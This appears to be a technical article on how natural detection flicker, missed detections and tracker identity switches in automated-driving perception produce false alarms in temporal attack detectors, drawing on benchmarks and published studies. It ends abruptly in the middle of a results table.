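# Natural detection flicker and identity switches as a source of false alarms in driving perception

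## How a car turns video into tracked objects, and what a temporal attack detector checks

Several times a second, an automated car's software takes in camera images, and on many vehicles also laser scans (lidar) and radar returns, and turns them into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. Consecutive lists are often inconsistent. A parked van can appear in one, be missing from the next and return a tenth of a second later, though nothing on the street has changed. Flicker is a change in a model's output between nearby frames that no change in the scene explains. The model may lose an object, regain it, give it another label or put its box in the wrong place.

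Flicker happens without any attacker, but attacks can produce the same symptoms. To look for attacks, security researchers have built temporal attack detectors, which raise an alarm when perception outputs are inconsistent across frames. Nearly all driving is benign, meaning that no attack takes place, so a detector's practical value depends heavily on how often ordinary flicker triggers it.

### From scores to boxes

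For each video frame, the detector, a neural network, outputs many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops every box below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.5. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same car, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily. A single car ahead of the camera then has one box, labeled "car", with a score of, for example, 0.82.

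The threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or a no, so a small change in the score can remove a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, if a car's score drops from 0.52 to 0.48 between two frames, every later stage receives no detection of that car in the second frame.

Both the tracker and the people who grade detectors need a way to judge whether two boxes refer to the same object. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels, the total area is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. If a pedestrian's box is only 20 pixels wide, the same 20-pixel shift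 leaves no overlap and the IoU is 0.

In *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the driving dataset of that name, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) dropped IoU from their scoring partly because of this collapse for small objects. They count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, which means within 2 metres for several of their measures. The older KITTI benchmark requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. The shifted car box above, at 0.67, would be a miss under KITTI's rule, but a 2-metre rule might well accept it. Because the rules differ, miss counts from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

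### From boxes to tracks

A tracker links boxes across successive frames into numbered tracks, each containing the boxes that the tracker attributes to one object. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (Xu, Hedemalm et al., 2026) divides the common design, tracking by detection, into four modules: detection, a motion model, data association and lifecycle management.

The motion model predicts where the car ahead should be now from its last estimated position and velocity. At constant velocity, the prediction is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time, so a car moving at 15 metres per second should be 1.5 metres further on after a tenth of a second. Data association then pairs predictions with new boxes. Some trackers compare them by IoU and find the best overall assignment. Others use the distance between centres and match the nearest pairs first. When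 a pair matches, a Kalman filter (a standard method for blending a prediction with a noisy measurement) corrects the estimate, which the motion model uses for its next prediction.

Lifecycle management handles unmatched boxes and tracks. A box that matches no existing track starts a new track with a new number. A track that matches no box can continue for a while on prediction alone, until the tracker deletes it.

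*Bridging Perspectives* (Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker, ByteTrackV2, that also tries to match low-scoring boxes to existing tracks, which reduces broken tracks. The paper also describes query-based trackers, in which a network carries an internal representation of each object into the next frame without a separate matching step. In one of these, an object keeps its number as long as it is detected with high confidence, so it can still lose that number if its score drops.

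An invented example shows how the failures arise. The camera takes 10 frames a second, the car is in plain view throughout, and the threshold is 0.5. After losing the car, both trackers output their own predicted box for one frame (in brackets below), then nothing until a matching box appears. The only difference is that tracker A keeps an unmatched track in memory for five frames, while tracker B deletes it after two.

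| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Box survives threshold | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Track number, tracker A | 7 | 7 | (7) | 7 | 7 | (7) | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| Track number, tracker B | 7 | 7 | (7) | 7 | 7 | (7) | – | – | 12 | 12 |

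The missed detection in frame 3 is the simplest form of flicker. It is a miss run of length one, where a miss run is an unbroken series of frames in which a visible object goes undetected. Both trackers bridge the gap, so the car stays continuous in their output. The flicker can therefore trigger a monitor attached to the detector's output, where the car disappears and reappears, without triggering one attached to the tracker's output.

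Frames 6 to 8 form a miss run of three, too long for the single predicted box to cover. In tracker A the car comes back as number 7. This is a fragmentation, which means that the track of a real object breaks off and later resumes. In tracker B the car comes back as number 12. This is an identity switch, because the same real object now has a different track number. The detections are identical in the two rows, and the results differ because of a setting in the tracker.

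When a tracker keeps undetected objects in memory for a long time, their tracks run on prediction alone, so they drift and may pick up another object's box. Identity switches can also happen without missed detections. When two cars pass close to each other, the tracker can assign each car's box to the other's track, swapping their ID numbers even though both cars were detected in every frame. Xu and colleagues call mismatches the primary cause of identity switches.

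Counting rules have also changed. Since February 2021, KITTI has counted a change of number after a gap as an identity switch, according to its tracking page, cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*. The benchmark recalculated its own tables, but earlier papers may leave out events like the one in tracker B.

Benchmarks also weigh gaps by their effect on driving safety, which differs from their effect on the number of false alarms. Caesar and colleagues introduced a score for the longest gap in each track, arguing that many short fragmentations may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. That seems right for path planning, but a monitor that raises an alarm at every gap would raise ten alarms for ten short gaps and only one for a long gap. In the nuScenes comparison, the camera-based detector had the best longest-gap score but also the most fragmentations,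 so a system that scores well on longest gap could be the worse one to put such a monitor on.

### What the monitor takes for granted

A temporal attack detector relies on the premise that real objects persist, move smoothly and keep their class. Attacked outputs often violate it. A hostile patch may work only from some distances and angles, so that the targeted object appears and disappears in the detections, or a false label may not match the way the object moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a monitor that checks for this mismatch between label and motion.

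The premise is hard to dispute as a claim about objects, but the monitor receives only the output of the detector and tracker. Even on clean video, that output does not persist as the objects do, because scores cross thresholds and trackers mismatch boxes without any attack. An inconsistency is therefore evidence of a perception error, and a monitor needs some further reason to attribute the error to an attacker.

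Man and colleagues list attacks that remove an object, create one, misclassify one or hijack a tracker, and natural errors can resemble each of these. A run of missed detections looks like a removal, and a car that returns under a new number looks like a creation. A flickering label looks like a misclassification, and an identity switch can look like a hijacked track. In the ten frames above, tracker B's output contains an apparent removal and an apparent creation within one second.

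A monitor can use their threat model's assumption that an attacker has to cause misclassification over several consecutive frames to affect the car's decisions. If that holds, the one-frame loss at frame 3 is poor evidence of an attack, and the three-frame loss is harder to judge.

### The driving datasets

Five public datasets matter most for counting detection flicker and identity switches. KITTI dates from 2012 and comes from Karlsruhe. nuScenes covers driving in Boston and Singapore. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gathered videos from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States, and its tracking set of 2,000 videos is the relevant part here. Waymo Open comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. The newest dataset, *MAN TruckScenes* (Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues, 2024), contains truck recordings from German roads and freight terminals.

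| Dataset | Sensors | Clip length | Labelled frames per second | Clips (training / validation / test) | Total hours | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI tracking | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | about 380 frames on average (training) | every frame | 21 / – / 29 | about 0.2 (training only) | cvlibs; Yu and colleagues; Fent and colleagues |
| nuScenes | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 20 s | 2 | 1,000 in all | 5.5 | Caesar and colleagues |
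| BDD100K tracking | camera, GPS, motion sensor | about 40 s | 5 | 1,400 / 200 / 400 | about 22 | Yu and colleagues |
| Waymo Open | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | about 20 s | 10 | 1,150 in all | 6.4 | Fent and colleagues; Caesar and colleagues |
| MAN TruckScenes | 4 cameras, 6 lidars, 6 radars | about 20 s | 2 | about 523 / 75 / 149 | 4.2 | Fent and colleagues |

Some of these entries are calculated. The BDD100K hours are 2,000 clips times 40 seconds, and the TruckScenes clip counts apply the published split of 70, 10 and 20 percent to 747 scenes. KITTI's training set has about 8,000 frames, or about 13 minutes if the frame rate is 10 a second. Other papers give 1.5 hours for KITTI, but that figure is for 22 scenes, so it does not describe the 50 tracking sequences. The Waymo figures are second-hand, and an earlier paper by Caesar and colleagues gives 1,000 scenes and 5.5 hours.

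These are small amounts of driving. The TruckScenes validation set lasts about 25 minutes, so even if a monitor stayed silent throughout, its true rate could still be as high as seven false alarms an hour. (The usual 95 percent bound for zero observed events is 3 divided by the hours observed, assuming that alarms occur independently.) The driving is also not typical. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand from 15 hours of recordings, favoring dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations, and Fent and colleagues chose theirs from more than 25 hours, also favoring difficult scenes. An hourly rate from either set therefore describes selected scenes rather than ordinary driving.

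The labelling rate also hides short detection losses. The nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second and the lidar makes 20 scans, but the team sampled both at 2 per second to keep the two sensors well aligned (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). This leaves five unlabelled camera images between consecutive labelled ones, so a detector can miss an object for up to five images, about 0.4 seconds, without affecting the benchmark's scores. If a run of *k* missed images starts at a random moment, it includes a labelled image with probability *k*/6 (for *k* up to 6), so five out of six single-image losses don't affect the scores. A loss that includes exactly one labelled image may have lasted anywhere from one image to eleven, which is most of a second.

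TruckScenes also leaves most of its images unlabelled, since its cameras record 10 a second and only 2 of those are labelled. In the ten-frame example, the detector gets a perfect score if the labels fall on frames 5 and 10, but is scored as missing the car half the time if they fall on frames 1 and 6. BDD100K leaves five images unlabelled between labels, but its cameras record 30 a second, so those five cover only about a sixth of a second.

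Sparse frames also make the tracker predict movement over longer distances. According to Fent and colleagues, 40 percent of the objects in TruckScenes move faster than 20 metres per second, which is more than 10 metres between labelled frames. If a tracker runs only on labelled frames, its identity switches reflect tracking at 2 frames per second. A tracker running at the full camera rate predicts over shorter distances but has more chances per second to make a mistake, so the benchmark figure doesn't show whether it would switch identities more or less often.

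Interpolating the labels can get around part of this problem. The nuScenes release includes the unlabelled images, and in a preliminary analysis Caesar and colleagues found that labels at 2 per second can be interpolated reliably to 10 or 20 per second. To measure fast flicker, a researcher could run a detector on every image and compare its output with the interpolated boxes. Real objects move smoothly, so their positions can be interpolated, but a detector's misses have to be observed image by image.

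The labels can also make a detector look less stable than it is. Fong and colleagues point out that nuScenes includes objects that lidar or radar detected but the camera could not see. A camera-only detector is penalized for missing them, even though an object hidden from the camera does not count as a miss run as defined above.

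## Why a visible object disappears for a few frames

Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, point out that a neural network is deterministic, so it returns the same detections if it processes the same frame twice. When a detector misses a parked car in one frame and finds it again in the next, something in the pixels must have changed. If the car's score was already close to the threshold, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

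### How often a score crosses the threshold

Suppose a car's score averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from frame to frame, and the threshold is 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the detector misses the car whenever its score falls more than one standard deviation below average, which happens in about 16 percent of frames. The table repeats the calculation for other values, at 10 frames a second.

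| Average score | Standard deviation | Share of frames missed | Missed frames per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.8% | 29 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 15.9% | 95 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 30.9% | 185 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.13% | 0.8 |

Raising the average from 0.55 to 0.65 cuts the misses by a factor of more than a hundred, so a few borderline objects can produce nearly all the flicker in a scene. A lower threshold would keep these objects, but fainter ones would become borderline, and the detector would report more things that aren't there.

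The number of interruptions a monitor receives depends on how the missed frames are grouped, as well as on their share of all frames. If each frame's score were independent of the last, the 95 missed frames in the second row would form about 80 runs of consecutive misses a minute, most of them one frame long. But neighbouring frames share lighting and background, so low scores probably cluster. If the average run lasted five frames, the same 95 misses would form only 19 runs.

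Some of the causes below lower an object's average score, and others make the score vary more. They can also combine. For example, dusk may lower a car's score to 0.55, which is low enough for sensor noise to make the detection flicker.

### Occlusion

When a parked van covers a pedestrian's legs, the detector's confidence score usually drops because less of the person is visible. KITTI's labels grade occlusion as 0 (fully visible), 1 (partly occluded), 2 (largely occluded) or 3 (unknown). nuScenes sorts objects into four bins by how much of each is visible in the camera images: 0–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 percent.

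*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector YOLOv8x missed 3 percent of visible pedestrians in the KITTI dataset, 10 percent of partly occluded ones and 27 percent of largely occluded ones. These rates come from still images, so they don't show how long a pedestrian stays undetected. They may also be lower than they would be on other streets, because the detector had trained on other KITTI images. A KITTI-trained detector had an average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) of 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, compared with 0.88 on KITTI.

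According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding any single body joint is enough to significantly raise the miss rate of pedestrian detectors. A typical case is a person behind a vehicle with only the head and upper body showing. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. If the same holds for one person while walking, their detection score would dip slightly with every step, but the study compared groups of pedestrians and didn't test this.

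A person half a metre wide, walking at 1.4 metres per second behind a parked van, takes about 0.36 seconds to go from fully visible to fully hidden as seen from a stationary car. At 10 frames a second, that is three or four frames over which the detector becomes steadily more likely to miss the person. If the van is 5 metres long, the person is then fully hidden for about 3.2 seconds, or 32 frames. These frames are not a miss run, because the camera cannot see the person. However, a monitor attached to the detector's output still registers that the person disappeared and reappeared, and the list of boxes does not distinguish hidden frames from missed ones.

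Onyenweaku and colleagues propose a way to recognize occlusion without occlusion labels. Their software estimates a pedestrian's distance twice, once from the height of the box and once from a depth map, which is computed from the image alone and gives an estimated distance to each surface. The two estimates roughly agree when the pedestrian is visible, but when an obstacle is in the way, the depth estimate is too short because the box usually still spans the whole body and the nearest surface inside it belongs to the obstacle. For an occluded pedestrian in one KITTI frame, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6.

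Comparing this disagreement between a heavily occluded pedestrian and a visible one correctly identifies the more occluded one about 91 percent of the time. A monitor could compute it before the detector loses the pedestrian and use it to predict the loss. The method is weaker for partly occluded pedestrians (78 percent), and on the team's own recording from a low-mounted robot camera, it did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The team tested it only on pedestrians, in daylight or simulation.

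### Flashing lights, glare and darkness

Emergency lights provide the clearest recorded case of threshold crossing. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a white Honda Civic through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with blue and red emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four common detectors on every frame. With the lights off, detection confidence for the car stayed above 0.9. With them on, it fluctuated repeatedly and fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. For one detector, SSD, confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

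The detectors' confidence scores rise and fall in time with a police car's flashing lights. In dashcam footage, the frequency spectrum of the scores had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded. If a score fell below the detection threshold once per cycle and stayed there for a third of the cycle, the detector would miss a parked police car for about a quarter of a second at a time, 78 times a minute. The size of the drop depends heavily on the type of lamp. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car at 0.9 or higher in 90 percent of frames, but with red and blue lights, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

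Darkness made the effect worse. Feldman and colleagues filmed another car from 5 metres away as daylight faded. With the car's lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept the car throughout, so flashing lights at night don't always cause a loss. Losses did occur in the dashcam footage, and adding any one of three trackers did not repair them.

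These were general-purpose detectors trained on everyday photographs, and the software inside a Tesla may behave differently. Feldman and colleagues describe the lights both as an ordinary hazard and as a possible attack, in which someone deliberately switches on such lights near a target car. This is a problem for a temporal attack detector because the same images could come from either.

Evidence on sun glare is weaker. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that small changes in the sun's altitude strongly affect stop-sign detection in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its severe-glare case doesn't isolate the effect of glare, because the sign is also adversarially altered. It also places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun wouldn't cause glare. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) report a 35 percent drop in accuracy on signs and traffic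 lights when glare saturates the image (*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*). Most of their disturbances are synthetic, and they set each one to last 2 to 5 seconds, so the study can't show how long glare interrupts detection on a real road.

Detectors usually lose objects more slowly at nightfall. Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, followed a parked pickup truck through an evening. The detector, an early version of YOLO, gave it a confidence of 0.80 at 8 pm and 0.64 at 9 pm, and had lost it by 10 pm. Across their cameras, it detected 80 percent of cars by day but 12 percent at night. It also mistook street lamps for headlights and reported cars that did not exist. Detectors have improved greatly since then, so these percentages are out of date, but a slow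 decline in confidence still brings a score into the range where small disturbances matter.

### The camera's own adjustments

Paul and colleagues studied much smaller disturbances. In recorded street video with little movement, they found the number of cars and people detected varied noticeably from frame to frame while the true number hardly changed. To find out why, they built a static scene from model cars and people, filmed it with a fixed network camera, and removed possible causes one at a time. They mainly measured the largest change in correct detections between two consecutive frames, as a percentage of the objects present.

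With the detector YOLOv5, this figure was 17.4 percent for compressed video under a fluorescent lamp, whose flicker is too fast for most people to notice. It fell to 13.0 percent with uncompressed frames from the camera, and to 8.7 percent with both uncompressed frames and a flicker-free lamp. A second detector, EfficientDet, still varied by up to 13.0 percent with motion, compression and lamp flicker all removed.

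The remaining possible cause was the camera. Video cameras continually adjust their exposure time and gain (signal amplification) to make footage look smooth, which can make successive images of an unchanged scene differ slightly. Paul and colleagues could not read the exposure time of each frame, but they could limit it. When they lowered the maximum from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest change fell from 13.0 to 8.7 percent.

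This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The two-frame percentages are all close to multiples of 1/23, so the scene probably contained 23 objects. If so, the improvement means that two objects changed in the worst pair of frames instead of three. The study's significance tests compare the average number of detections, which can rise without the detections becoming steadier. A shorter exposure also changes the picture, and random sensor noise makes frames differ even when the settings are fixed. The experiment shows convincingly that detections vary on a static scene, but it is still a hypothesis that automatic exposure is the main reason. The team partly concedes this by calling its test a partial validation.

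*ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding on moving cars. It describes current detectors briefly missing visible objects in dashcam video, which it calls "detector flicker". It attributes the misses to partial occlusion, motion blur, and changes in lighting and apparent size, but does not test camera settings separately. On a real road, shade and tunnels change the brightness far more than anything in the laboratory scene did, so automatic exposure has more to correct.

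The compression result matters mainly for interpreting benchmarks. BDD100K's clips are compressed recordings, but a car can pass raw images straight to its detector, so flicker counts from such clips may overstate how often detections flicker in the vehicle.

### Distance and motion blur

An object's height in the image is *h* = *fS*/*z*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *S* the object's real height and *z* its distance. The table applies this to a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, assuming a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It also gives the IoU if the detector puts the box 2 pixels too far to one side, and the number of lidar points on the body, assuming laser beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally.

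| Distance | Height × width in pixels | IoU after a 2-pixel error | Lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 90 × 30 | 0.88 | about 110 |
| 50 m | 36 × 12 | 0.71 | about 18 |
| 100 m | 18 × 6 | 0.50 | about 4 |

If the software halves the image before detection to save time, the pedestrian at 100 metres is only 9 pixels tall. With so few pixels, noise and background make up more of the detector's input, and the score tends to fall. At 100 metres, a 2-pixel position error is also enough to fail a matching rule that requires an IoU above 0.5.

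Lidar has a similar problem because the number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance. At 100 metres, the four or so points on a pedestrian lie in two or three rows. If the car pitches by 0.2 degrees over a bump, the beams shift by half a row, so one scan may catch three rows of the pedestrian and the next only two. Dark clothing reflects less light, which can remove more points. These figures come from geometry alone, and real returns would be fewer.

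A detector can keep losing a distant object for a long time. A car moving at 15 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds, or 33 frames at 10 frames per second, to close the distance to a standing pedestrian from 100 to 50 metres, and the detector may lose the pedestrian several times on the way. Another car travelling 100 metres ahead at the same speed could remain borderline for detection for minutes.

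Poor light shortens the distance at which detectors work reliably. *AdvSerial* (2026), a paper on attacking pedestrian detectors, includes a test without the attack, in which a person walks from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. A detection counts as a failure if the label is wrong or if the confidence or IoU is 0.5 or less. In good light, the detectors were stable across their effective ranges, but in poor light they lost 2 to 5 metres of stable range. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.4 to 3.6 seconds to cover that distance, while a car approaching at 14 metres per second covers it in a tenth of the time.

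Motion blur depends on how far the image moves while the shutter is open. If the car turns at 30 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the view rotates by 0.3 degrees, which is about 5 pixels with the same camera. That smears the pedestrian at 100 metres by almost their full width and the one at 20 metres by about a sixth of their width. At night, a 30-millisecond exposure would triple the blur. Blur from a turn lasts as long as the turn, perhaps a second or two, whereas a pothole might blur only a frame or two.

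Detectors seem to lose fine detail before they lose whole objects. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that its software found licence plates in about 99 percent of frames on average, with a range of 95 to 100 percent across recording sessions. Reading the characters was less reliable and typically failed under blur or at a steep angle. Even a 1 percent miss rate at 10 frames a second would mean six missed frames a minute for a single plate. Joshi and colleagues report a 45 percent loss of accuracy for signs and lights from blur, defocus and rolling shutter (distortion from a sensor reading the image line by line). They combine the three effects, so the share due to blur is unknown.

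### Real disappearances, and losses a monitor could foresee

Real disappearances and detector errors are hard to count separately on driving video. Taherin and colleagues ran three detectors on the 200 validation clips of BDD100K's tracking set, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. Their software tracks each object with a Kalman filter. When the detector returns no match for an established object, the software can fill in the filter's predicted box for up to two frames in a row. It filled in at least one box on 56 to 61 percent of the frames on which a detector ran.

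That percentage is per frame, and a frame can contain many objects. If each frame had ten established objects that failed independently, a failure rate of 8 or 9 percent per object would produce it. Some of the failures are objects that really left view, such as a car that went behind a truck, and others may be false detections that were correctly dropped.

Many were probably errors, though. When Taherin and colleagues added this filling-in to their system, average precision rose from 0.577 to 0.617, which suggests that the filled-in boxes often landed on labelled objects. The version with filling-in also ran the detector on more frames, which may explain part of the gain. How often the software filled in boxes varied greatly with traffic, from 96 percent of frames in one dense city clip to 4 percent in one sparse highway clip.

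A monitor could predict some of these losses from data the car already has. A tracked object moving behind a nearer one will probably vanish, and a box 18 pixels tall is at risk in any conditions. The car's motion sensors detect turns that cause blur, and image brightness shows when night has lowered the scores. When noise or a small exposure change pushes a score below the threshold, the monitor can't predict the exact frame, although the object's recent scores show whether it was borderline.

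Access to scores below the threshold would also help, because a monitor could then distinguish a slight dip from a collapse. But even a collapse doesn't prove an attack, since the emergency lights caused one in SSD's score.

Ignoring foreseeable losses also creates a security risk. If a monitor ignores the disappearance of small or partly hidden objects, an attacker can target them. One such object is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, which is among the objects a car most needs to keep detecting. The monitor could instead require stronger evidence before raising an alarm about such objects, but it would then react later to a real attack.

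## How unstable object detectors are, as measured

Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, would stay the same if the frames of a video were shuffled. To compute it, an evaluator pools the boxes from every frame, ranks them by confidence, and averages the precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found).

Suppose a car is in view for ten frames. Detector A finds it only in frames 1 to 5, and detector B finds it in every odd-numbered frame. If their boxes and scores are equally good, they have the same average precision, because each finds the car five times out of ten. But A's output switches between "detected" and "missed" once, while B's switches nine times.

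The standard score for trackers, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), has a similar weakness. It is 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / (labelled objects), with each count summed over all frames. If a tracker outputs only detected boxes and keeps the same number for the car through the gaps, A and B both score 0.5. If it also fills one frame of each gap with a predicted box, B rises to 1.0 and A only to 0.6, so the detector that flickers far more gets the better score. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same general point, that a well-built tracker hides the instability of its detector.

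### Counting changes along a track

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, proposed an early measure of stability for video detectors. They match detections to labelled objects and compute three errors for each object's track:

- The fragment error is *f*/(*t* − 1), where *t* is the length of the track in frames and *f* is the number of times the object changes between detected and missed.
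- The centre-position error is the standard deviation of the box centre's horizontal offset, divided by the object's true width, plus the standard deviation of its vertical offset, divided by the true height.
- The scale-and-ratio error is the standard deviation of √(detected area / true area) plus the standard deviation of (detected aspect ratio / true aspect ratio).

They average each error over all tracks and add the results, so lower totals mean steadier detection. The invented track below shows the calculation for a car whose true box stays 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high.

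| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected box (pixels) | 100 × 50 | 110 × 50 | missed | 90 × 50 | 100 × 50 |
| Centre too far right by | 0 | 4 | – | −4 | 0 |
| Centre too low by | 5 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| IoU with the true box | 0.82 | 0.75 | – | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The car's status changes twice in four steps, so the fragment error is 2/4 = 0.5. The horizontal offsets are 0, 0.04, −0.04 and 0 of the car's width, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The vertical offset is always a tenth of the height, which is inaccurate but stable, so its standard deviation is zero and the centre-position error is 0.028. The standard deviations for size and shape are 0.035 and 0.071, which add up to 0.106. The total is 0.63, and the single missed frame accounts for almost four-fifths of it.

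The fragment error counts interruptions and ignores their length. If the evaluator required an IoU of 0.8, frames 2 and 4 would also count as misses, but the status would still change only twice and the error would stay at 0.5. If the required IoU were 0.85, no frame would count as a detection and the error would fall to zero. A detector that never finds an object is therefore perfectly stable by this measure. That is reasonable for estimating false alarms, because an object has to appear in the output before it can disappear.

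Zhang and Wang's error totals are hard to convert into event counts because they average over all confidence and IoU thresholds, whereas a car's detector runs at one setting of each. They tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the older ACF, on cars from KITTI and on pedestrian videos from the MOT Challenge, a tracking benchmark. The best combination of improvements cut the total error by 0.03 to 0.06, or 8 to 15 percent. If the smaller cut corresponds to the smaller percentage, the total error was about 0.4 before the improvements.

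The improvements affected different parts of the error. Averaging overlapping boxes, instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one, made detection steadier and more accurate. Copying detections into neighbouring frames along the estimated motion mainly reduced the fragment error, but the method also copies backwards in time, so a moving car could use it only with a delay. Smoothing boxes with a simple tracker made them steadier but hardly changed accuracy.

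### Consistency between neighbouring frames

Tung, Goel and colleagues, in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, use a simpler measure at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7. For two neighbouring frames, they take all labelled objects present in both and compute

consistency = (objects in both frames − objects detected in only one) / (objects in both frames),

then average over the video. If two people are visible in both frames and the detector loses one of them in the second, the consistency is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. On the five-frame track, the four pairs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. For a single track, consistency is always one minus the fragment error.

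Four detectors tested on eleven MOT Challenge videos, two of which come from KITTI, had consistency scores of 83.2 to 97.1 percent. This means that between 2.9 and 16.8 percent of objects switched between detected and missed from one frame to the next. At 10 frames a second, the average object would disappear about 9 to 50 times a minute, counting two switches for each disappearance and return.

That range is probably too high for a car's own detector. The four networks had general-purpose training on everyday photographs, most of the videos show pedestrians, and 0.7 is a strict threshold. A few people in a crowd whose detections are borderline may also account for most of the changes. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be nearly one disappearance a minute for each object in view.

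Tung and colleagues also tried to steady the detectors by processing the images first. Sharpening the images and then compressing them in the WebP format raised consistency by 5.1 percentage points for Faster R-CNN but only 1.3 points for SSD. Compression alone added 0.4 to 0.7 points. This seems to conflict with Paul and colleagues, who found that detections were steadier on uncompressed frames. The results may differ because compressing each image separately removes some noise, while video compression handles successive frames differently and so makes them less alike. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

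### The worst frame nearby

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues measured how often a model that is right on one frame fails within ten frames before or after it, about a third of a second either way. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 general-interest videos, and human reviewers discarded neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different. They then scored each model on the chosen frames, and again on the remaining neighbour of each frame where the model did worst.

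Three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 percentage points of average precision. One version of Faster R-CNN, for example, fell from 62.8 to 48.8. Scoring only the boxes and ignoring the class labels still produced drops of 10.6 to 12.4 points, so wrong labels explain only part of the instability. Real changes in the scene explain little of it, at least for image classifiers. When reviewers removed dissimilar frames, the classifiers' drop shrank by only one or two points.

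These numbers look worse than ordinary frame-to-frame flicker because the score takes the worst of about 20 frames. A typical image classifier in the study was right on 67.5 percent of the chosen frames and 52.5 percent of the worst neighbouring frames, so about 22 percent of its correct answers had a failure nearby. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 1.2 percent per frame would produce this, because 1 − 0.988²⁰ is about 0.22. Failures in neighbouring frames probably cluster, so the true rate per frame is probably higher.

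### The Stability Index for 3D detectors

Many automated vehicles need three-dimensional boxes, each with a position in metres, a heading and a size. Wang and colleagues designed their Stability Index for such boxes. It compares the detector's output for the same object at two moments half a second apart.

Objects move in half a second, so the two boxes can't be compared directly. The method first expresses each detected box relative to the object's true box at that moment, which removes the real motion and leaves only the errors. It then computes four numbers between 0 and 1. Position stability is the IoU of the two boxes after giving them the same size and heading, so that only their centres differ. Extent stability and heading stability are calculated in the same way, except that a heading difference of 45 degrees or more scores zero. Confidence stability is

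1 − |*c*₁ − *c*₂| / (*c*₉₉ − *c*₁),

with a minimum of zero. In the numerator, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two confidence scores. The denominator is the gap between the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the detector's scores, which prevents a detector from looking stable merely because its scores span a narrow range. The index is the confidence stability multiplied by the average of the other three.

For example, suppose a detector's confidence in a parked car falls from 0.80 to 0.62, and its scores span a range of 0.9. The confidence stability is 1 − 0.18/0.9 = 0.80. If the position, extent and heading values are 0.85, 0.92 and 0.93, their average is 0.90 and the index is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If no detection matches the object at one of the two moments, the index for that pair is zero.

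Wang and colleagues scored eleven detectors on Waymo's 202 validation clips. The table gives results for seven of them, all in percent. Accuracy here is average precision weighted by how well the detector estimates heading.

| Detector | Vehicle accuracy | Vehicle index | Pedestrian index | Cyclist index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 72.6 | 81.4 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| PointPillars | 72.8 | 80.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
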